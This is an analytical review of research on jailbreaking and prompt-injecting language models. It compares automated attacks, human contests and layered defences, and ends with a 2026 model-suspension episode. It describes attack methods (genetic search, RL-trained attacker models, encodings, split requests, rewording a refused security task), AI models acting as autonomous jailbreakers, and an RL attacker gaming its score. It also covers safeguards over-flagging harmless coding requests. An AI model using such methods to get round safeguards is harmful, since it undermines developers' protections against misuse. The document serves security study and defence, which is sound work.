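Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 add text to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The other two rely on a secret. One of these, Data Sentinel, prompts a second model to repeat a hidden key while reading a suspicious text, and treats the text as an attack if that model fails to repeat the key.

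The researchers chose the automated attacks they expected to work best against each defense, so the results aren't a ranking of the attacks. They ran the gradient-based attack, a version of GCG, only against RPO, a defense that adds an automatically optimized safety prompt. The gradient-based attack worked on 96% of harmful requests, and reinforcement learning worked on 98%.

For the reinforcement-learning attack, the researchers started with a language model without safety training and ran 32 sessions of five tries each per test case. After each try, the model received the target's reply and a score. This attack succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two of the defenses that rely on training. Progress was sometimes sudden. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model's simple early attempts all failed, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly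 refined them.

Training an attacking model can also reward tricks that reveal little about the defense. Against StruQ, the model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

The evolutionary (genetic) search was run against eight defenses. The targets were simulated agents that handled messages, calendars and travel plans, and the attacker could hide text in the data the agents read. The search could make up to 800 queries on each of 80 test cases. The table shows its success rate against seven of the defenses, each combined with two models, and, for comparison, the success rate of a fixed attack text that came with the benchmark.

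| Defense | Fixed text, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries per success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
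| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The search succeeded in 96% of test cases against the eighth defense, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the search succeeded against it in about half to four-fifths of cases. Resistance to known attack texts is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can adapt.

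The search also succeeded more often when it was given details of the defense. One defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without those details and 95% with them.

The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Its attacks used encodings, other languages and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among them.

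### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote the text the agent would read, watched its reasoning and actions, and then got an automatic verdict. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defense protected it. In 29 scenarios, the automated search had attacked the same combination of task, model and defense as the contestants.

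At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20. People also seemed to need fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50. However, the 100% success rate for people counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The query counts also seem to be per person. If so, 200 people using 50 queries each could have sent 10,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search.

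The search ran only once per scenario. Results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped considerably. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs per scenario would break about 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others.

Other differences favored the search. Contestants had to make the agent carry out the attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers dropped the requirement to finish the user's task when they counted successes for their main results, but contestants had already spent effort on meeting it. When the search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, while contestants didn't know whether there was a filter.

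Individual results were much closer to those of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which could easily be due to chance. The other two did worse than the search. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a crowd can find attacks that one run of a search misses, but little evidence that a skilled individual is better than the search.

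The contest's average success rates are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defense. The rate was probably higher with Spotlighting because different people attempted the two challenges, or because contestants resubmitted prompts that had already worked. The defense is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

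### The Crucible records

Mulla and colleagues work at Dreadnode, a company that runs a free website called Crucible. Its users attack language models to extract a secret or get around a restriction. They can type into a chat page or send requests from a program, for which the site provides sample code. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

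Only 2% of attempts succeeded. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything. For the main comparison, Mulla and colleagues counted all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single effort. This gave about 6,600 efforts, of which 347 (5.2%) involved automation.

| Type of effort | Number | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Partly automated | 187 | 63.1% |
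| Fully automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

The 69.5% figure counts mixed efforts as automated, even when the user found the solution by hand. This makes it hard to tell what the automation contributed, but it doesn't inflate the gap between the automated and manual rates. Counting mixed efforts as manual instead raises the manual rate only to about 48% and the automated rate to 76.9%.

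Self-selection is a bigger problem, because users chose whether to automate and might have done so mainly on easy challenges. The paper's figures for each challenge suggest that this does not explain the gap. If people working by hand had divided their efforts among the challenges as the automators did, they would still have solved only about 48%.

People who wrote attack programs, though, probably had more technical skill and cared more about succeeding than visitors who typed a few messages and left. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so persistence alone could account for much of the difference.

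Errors in telling manual sessions from automated ones may have made the gap look larger. Mulla and colleagues first labeled sessions with over 1,000 requests, or over 40 within a minute, as automated, and those with ten or fewer as manual. They trained a classifier on these labels and had two language models examine the sessions it flagged as suspicious. GPT-4o labeled 881 sessions as automated and Claude 3.7 labeled 580. The researchers say that one model's vote was enough to count a session as automated, yet their final count was 868, lower than GPT-4o's alone.

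They acknowledge that they probably mistook some manual sessions for automated ones. This was most likely to happen with people who worked steadily and sent many requests, who may well have succeeded more often than average. The rule for short sessions could cause the opposite error, because a program that succeeded within ten requests would count as manual.

Successful manual solutions were often faster than automated ones. Mulla and colleagues report a 5.2-fold difference, but their medians, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, imply almost 8-fold. Few people write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so the automated times come disproportionately from hard challenges. The researchers also measured time from a user's first attempt, so the automated times can include earlier manual failures and the time spent writing the program.

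People and programs can search in different ways. One person extracted a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. On another challenge, a program failed 613 times before a variation with a small misspelling worked. A person would probably have given up on that approach much earlier.

### How both results can hold

The 47.6% success rate on Crucible measures the success of individual efforts, while the 100% rate in the contest measures that of the crowd as a whole. A crowd can succeed at a task that almost all its members fail. For example, only 14 of the 311 people who tried Crucible's challenge "brig1" solved it, but it would count as broken by the contest's standard.

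Applying that standard to all 30 Crucible challenges nearly eliminates the gap. Together, manual efforts solved 28 of them, and efforts that used automation solved 29. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether we count individual efforts or the best result from a group. The similar totals don't show that the two methods were equally good, because there were 18 times as many manual efforts.

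Automation also differed between the two studies. The genetic search ran without human help after the researchers set it up. On Crucible, a person chose what the program should vary, and many users alternated between running the program and typing by hand. Mulla and colleagues therefore compared people who had tools with people who didn't. A person with a program can do better than a person without one, even if a large crowd does better than a program working alone.

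The targets were different too. In many Crucible challenges, attackers had to obtain a secret, so they knew immediately when an attempt had worked, and simple variations could eventually succeed. In the contest, people had to get an agent to take particular actions, often despite a defense they couldn't see.

### Known techniques in random combinations

Neither study separates what attackers already know from what they learn during an attack. A test by the nonprofit FAR.AI comes closer because its attacks never adapted to the target's replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. The techniques included 23 ways to present a forbidden request, such as role-play, as well as additions such as encodings, false claims of authority and follow-up questions.

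Timm and colleagues adapted the techniques instead of copying exact prompts, because they expected AI companies to have patched widely shared ones. The techniques could be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The red-teamer had to use all 23 presentations about equally often but could choose the additions that tended to work.

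The researchers tested requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per area and then on 24 others, and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half.

| Model | Random: universal jailbreaks out of 1,000 | Expert-guided: universal jailbreaks out of 500 | Average cost per random find |
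|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No find |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No find |

An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok, and 26 times as likely for Gemini. Someone attacking Gemini would need to try about 56 random combinations on average to find one, compared with about two from the expert's list. The expert's experience removed the need for most of the trial and error on Grok and Gemini, but made no visible difference on the other two models.

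The actual numbers of successes may be higher. People checked a sample of replies and found that the automatic evaluation had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes.

The expert mostly did better where random combinations were already working. Across the two weaker models and the five areas, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new ones. The design made that outcome likely, since the expert had to use the same 67 techniques and did not tailor them to each model.

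### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 figures are averages over many finds. Timm and colleagues estimate what it would cost an attacker to find just one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. If the attacker screens each combination on eight requests and then tests the promising ones on about 100, one jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. Without the screening step, the estimates rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

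For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. They use a statistical rule that after *n* independent failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average.

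This lower bound depends mostly on how many combinations the researchers tested. Grok and Gemini, the two strongest models, have the same $14,200 bound in biology, but that doesn't show that they are equally secure or how far their security exceeds the bound. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models but would have cost too much to run at this scale.

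All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the expert's time. But some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An amateur would still have to turn them into a working test program or try the combinations by hand.

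### Models that attack other models

Language models can now do much of the adaptive work too. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The attacking models received written instructions at the start and no further help. They planned privately, started with harmless messages and gradually moved toward the forbidden subject.

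The reported success rate of 97.14% means 68 of the 70 harmful requests got an answer with the highest harm score from at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs. Like the contest's 100%, this pooled figure hides large differences within the group. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it tended to reveal its plan. The four attackers together succeeded on only two requests against Claude 4 Sonnet.

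Hagendorff and colleagues argue that this makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their setup supports that claim for the weaker targets, since it needed no special training or complicated software. But the attacking models mostly used persuasion strategies listed in their instructions and showed little creativity, so someone still had to know which strategies to list.

Training can produce much stronger attackers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open models as attackers. The attacker could send up to five messages and respond to the target's answers, and a judge model scored every turn. Their best attacker, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 90–91% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, up from about 60% before training. It also succeeded on 82–93% against three small models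 it had not trained against.

Removing a model's safety training was not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models that no longer refused harmful requests, and these succeeded on only 11% to 55% of the requests against GPT-4.1. An amateur who downloads an uncensored model therefore gets one that will help with an attack but may not be good at it.

The trained attackers increasingly relied on a few ways of presenting a request, which is the same weakness that Tava found. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods for keeping the model's output varied, but neither restored real variety in strategy. GPT-4.1 and the three small models are much easier targets than the best models of 2026, so these results don't show how the attackers would do against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

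AI agents can also improve the attack algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new white-box attacks, test them and build on the results without human help. Against an open safety model from OpenAI, their attacks succeeded on up to 80% of new requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Like GCG, the agents' attacks can't run directly on a hosted chatbot.

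### Will people become less effective?

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) predicts that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will succeed less often as models improve. The researchers tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four methods that imitate human jailbreakers. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse to take part.

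More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To measure capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their forecast uses the formula

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

where *s* is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds, given up to 25 tries at each. The attacker's test score is *a*, the target's is *t*, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). For a human attacker, they assumed a test score of 89.8%, which gives the following predictions.

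| Target's test score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

No people took part in the experiment behind this apparently steep decline. The human row is based on an assumption about how a person's test score would translate into skill at jailbreaking. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points on a multiple-choice test cuts the formula's predicted success rate by two-thirds or more.

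Panfilov and colleagues point out that people keep learning and can apply a new trick to other tasks, so their ability isn't fixed. A community that shares its discoveries improves faster than any one member, but the prediction covers only a single attacker. Better attack methods can also shift the curve in the attacker's favor.

Panfilov and colleagues anticipated another exception. They warned that a test of general knowledge would miss a weak model's progress if it was trained specifically to jailbreak other models. A year later, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter attacker did very well against the much larger GPT-4.1. Panfilov and colleagues had noted that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets, and Microsoft's tests on small, older models don't show whether its attacker does too.

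The target's safeguards can matter more than its general capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their test scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. In FAR.AI's results, 385 of 500 expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These are all leading models released at around the same time, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain such a large gap. People may well find the best models harder to break in the future, but this will depend heavily on how much companies invest in safeguards.

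### Amateurs with automated tools

Amateurs can use automation too. The setup used by Hagendorff and colleagues automates what one participant in the experiment by Yu and colleagues did by hand with a second chatbot. A hobbyist could run such a setup overnight.

Automation of this kind shortens each iteration and allows many parallel attempts, but the feedback is still mostly the text of the target's reply. Judging which attempts look promising may also matter less when an attacker can try them all. When Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers better judges, the judges were better at picking the best single prompt but hardly changed the success rate when all 25 attempts counted.

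The attacking model can interrupt an automated attack. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after a successful jailbreak, citing safety concerns. Sending hundreds of similar requests also costs money and makes an attacker easier to notice, whereas a person who types a few messages looks like any other user.

Automated attacks still draw on what people discover. FAR.AI took many of its techniques from public communities, and the genetic search found no completely new strategy. Panfilov and colleagues cite several human discoveries, such as spreading a request over multiple messages, that automated methods had not found but that worked on many models once people knew about them. A program can make such a discovery more powerful by combining it with dozens of others and testing the results on every available model.

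On Crucible, more than half of the efforts that involved automation also included manual sessions. This makes it hard to tell from message counts how many people are attacking a system or how skilled they are. One user accounted for 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of all attempts in the study.

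## Frontier models with layered safeguards, 2025–2026

Failure has no consequences on a practice site such as Crucible, but a company that sells access to a leading model can block a persistent attacker's requests, close the account, and train a better classifier on the messages. Since 2025, some developers have used these measures together to protect their strongest models, mainly to prevent them from helping with biological weapons, chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. People still find jailbreaks for these models, but they learn less from each attempt, failed attempts can cost money, and an attack may soon stop working once it becomes public.

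### How each layer slows the search

When a safety classifier blocks a reply, the attacker usually learns only that the attempt failed, which is less than a written refusal reveals. If nearly all attempts fail, even that result is predictable and carries little information. When an attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, the average information in a pass or fail is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

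An attempt with a 50% chance of success gives the attacker 1 bit of information on average. An attempt with a 1% chance gives 0.08 bits, and one with a 0.1% chance gives 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs about 12 or 88 such attempts, respectively, to gain 1 bit.

An amateur who gets a reply past the classifier may still not know whether it is correct. Players of Gandalf can check a password in seconds, but someone without training in chemistry can't judge instructions for making a weapon. The only real test is to follow them, which is slow and dangerous.

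Account bans make trial and error expensive. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 leads to a serious jailbreak, nearly every attempt is blocked, and the company closes an account after 50 blocked messages. Finding a jailbreak by trial and error would then take about 2,000 accounts, or $40,000 at $20 per subscription. A patient attacker can reduce that cost by thinking longer about each message or practicing on other models first, but an attacker who uses a program to send thousands of variations can't avoid it as easily.

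Monitoring can catch attacks that the classifiers miss. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, according to the model's launch announcement. An attacker whose prompt works therefore can't be sure that it won't be detected later.

Developers can also respond to a new attack after seeing only a few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took a few jailbreaks, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on the results. With one example of each strategy, their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on less similar ones, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark used existing attacks, so it doesn't measure how quickly people would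 find the next variant. The result does explain why inventors now have more to lose by publishing a jailbreak. In 2023 a good forum prompt could keep working for months, but one public post may now give the developer enough material to block the whole family.

Updates can also set back an unfinished search. A hobbyist who needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak and has two hours each evening will take 15 days. If the developer retrains the classifier during that time, some of what the hobbyist has already learned may no longer hold.

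### A closed bounty and an open demo

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built on these ideas. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used language models to generate thousands of example requests and replies from it, and programs to translate and reword these, partly in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the model's reply token by token and can stop it mid-sentence.

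To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, paid red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They had to find one jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

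None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers at least as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for real use. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable classifier would perform. The partial successes are doubtful too, because many participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or got very long replies that scored points through length. One report appeared to answer everything because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. The researchers excluded it as a deployment fault, though a real attacker would benefit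 from such a failure whichever component caused it.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions related to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242–7,417) | about 3,700 |
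| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback on answers | After the first submission, which answers had passed, then one retry | An automated grader, as often as participants liked |
| People or teams who got all the answers | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Nobody passed all eight levels of the demo in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The one clearly universal jailbreak came from a team of two. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the other entrants used several separate jailbreaks. The most successful strategies were all known types, such as encodings, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. The reported number of participants may be too low, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level and the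 total probably leaves out anyone who tried that level and failed.

The demo doesn't prove that an open crowd is better than invited testers. Its participants faced fewer questions and could check each answer immediately, and the bounty's classifiers were unusually strict. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep building on what they had learned. On a commercial service, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those users found.

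Even with these advantages, the crowd took about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages to find one universal jailbreak. Successes were far more common in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, but each required only one harmful action, while a universal jailbreak had to produce eight detailed answers.

### Cheaper classifiers that see both sides

In the original design, one classifier checked only the input and the other only the output, so attackers could split a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

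This made the system more expensive to run, so the researchers added a cheap first check. In the final version, a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, monitors every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. An attacker who sees only text cannot observe these activations directly.

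Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
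| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and the one serious attack took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It used about one-fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. The most convincing improvement is the large drop in false alarms since the 2025 prototype.

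The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version's result is also consistent with the rate for the two versions before it. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers changed the questions and prizes between tests, and attempts by the same person are not independent.

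Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used hard science questions to test two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on these questions, but it scored 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would preserve more of the model's ability.

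### How long experts need

To measure robustness, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The time rose from about 10 minutes to over 7 hours, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as a 40-fold difference in effort.

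Seven hours is still only one day of work, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that robustness varies greatly by company and type of request. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the increase to seven hours doesn't represent safeguards in general. AISI also measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

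These times are not comparable with the 3,700 hours from the public demo, because the demo's total includes everyone who failed, while AISI counted the time of a skilled person who eventually succeeded. The two figures still suggest how much a beginner would have to learn before a seven-hour search became realistic. Expert time may become a less useful measure as programs do more of the work. In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that worked against this kind of safeguard.

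### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier is triggered, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests.

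Before the launch, participants in a bounty program had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside tester tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers in single-message tests. However, AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

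Within 48 hours, a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its main safeguards. It said Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

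The fallback to Opus 4.8 may explain the answers from another model, although Anthropic did not say so. If it does, the safeguard also misled the attacker about what had worked. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from screenshots, and they can't examine Anthropic's review of its own logs.

The report that caused the real trouble came from professional researchers at Amazon. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), the model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings in a call with the White House.

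On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Accounts of the cause differ slightly. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames Pliny's viral post, while Anthropic names only the Amazon report. CyberScoop says the administration was reportedly alarmed by Amazon's findings and another researcher's claim, so both may have contributed.

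### Was the suspension justified?

The government did not publish a detailed case. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who met Jassy, and that President Trump approved the decision soon afterward.

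Their reasoning is sound, since a simple rewording doesn't stay secret for long, but it doesn't address what an adversary would gain. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

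Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

These tests show what the Amazon researchers obtained, but they are less informative about what someone else could have obtained by the same method. Known and planted flaws can't easily reveal whether the reworded request would also have uncovered vulnerabilities that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the case for the suspension depends mainly on this claim.

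Moussouris, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request but said she was not paid for it, agreed with the company. In a quote from The Atlantic that Willison reproduces, she called this "the model working as intended" for defenders, who need to find flaws to repair them. Other security experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown access to dangerous new capabilities. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was less impressed with the safeguards, calling Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" and writing that people had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. The two views are compatible because a restriction can fail without giving an attacker anything new.

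Anthropic repaired the weakness anyway by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the replies that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier blocks the jailbreak but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, including work that defenders do every day. Programmers constantly ask models to fix code, and the wording rarely shows whether they mean to defend a system or attack it. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests are flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether the protection was worth it. The company already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and the Amazon technique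 was a minor jailbreak because it only bypassed the block on requests within that margin.

### Grading a jailbreak by its consequences

Part of the dispute arose because companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it was developing with partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. It uses four criteria, which the table applies to the two June incidents.

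| Criterion | What raises the score | Pliny's post | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further than existing tools allow | None, according to Anthropic | None, according to Anthropic, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks or targets | Pliny claimed several subjects | Several vulnerabilities, known or planted |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Unclear from the screenshots | Required several manual steps |
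| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Screenshots were public | Very easy, since it was a plain rewording |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however simple or famous it is. By Anthropic's account, both incidents are CJS-0. Pliny's leaked system prompt doesn't count, because the scale excludes such leaks and Anthropic publishes these prompts itself.

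A serious jailbreak might let many people with little skill or effort reliably find vulnerabilities that no other available model can find, across many kinds of software. According to Anthropic, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. Public attention is a poor guide to severity because it mostly depends on how easy a jailbreak is to discover, and a screenshot can spread widely without showing any capability gain.

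The scale makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't remove it. Someone who believed that the Amazon technique gave attackers even a small advantage would also have to count its high discoverability, and would rate it at a higher level. The decisive score depends on a comparison with other models. The developer usually has the best data for that comparison but also has an obvious interest in the result. Independent testers could check it by running the same task on other public models.

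The comparison also changes over time, so an old jailbreak's rating can fall as public models improve, even if no one fixes it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

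### What amateurs still contribute

Paid experts have the clearest lead in finding universal jailbreaks. They broke the two-stage classifier when bounty participants had not, and AISI made progress on Fable 5 in a short test, while bounty participants found nothing universal in over 1,000 hours. The comparison is not entirely fair to amateurs, because experts often have automated tools and sometimes better access. The bounties also included professionals.

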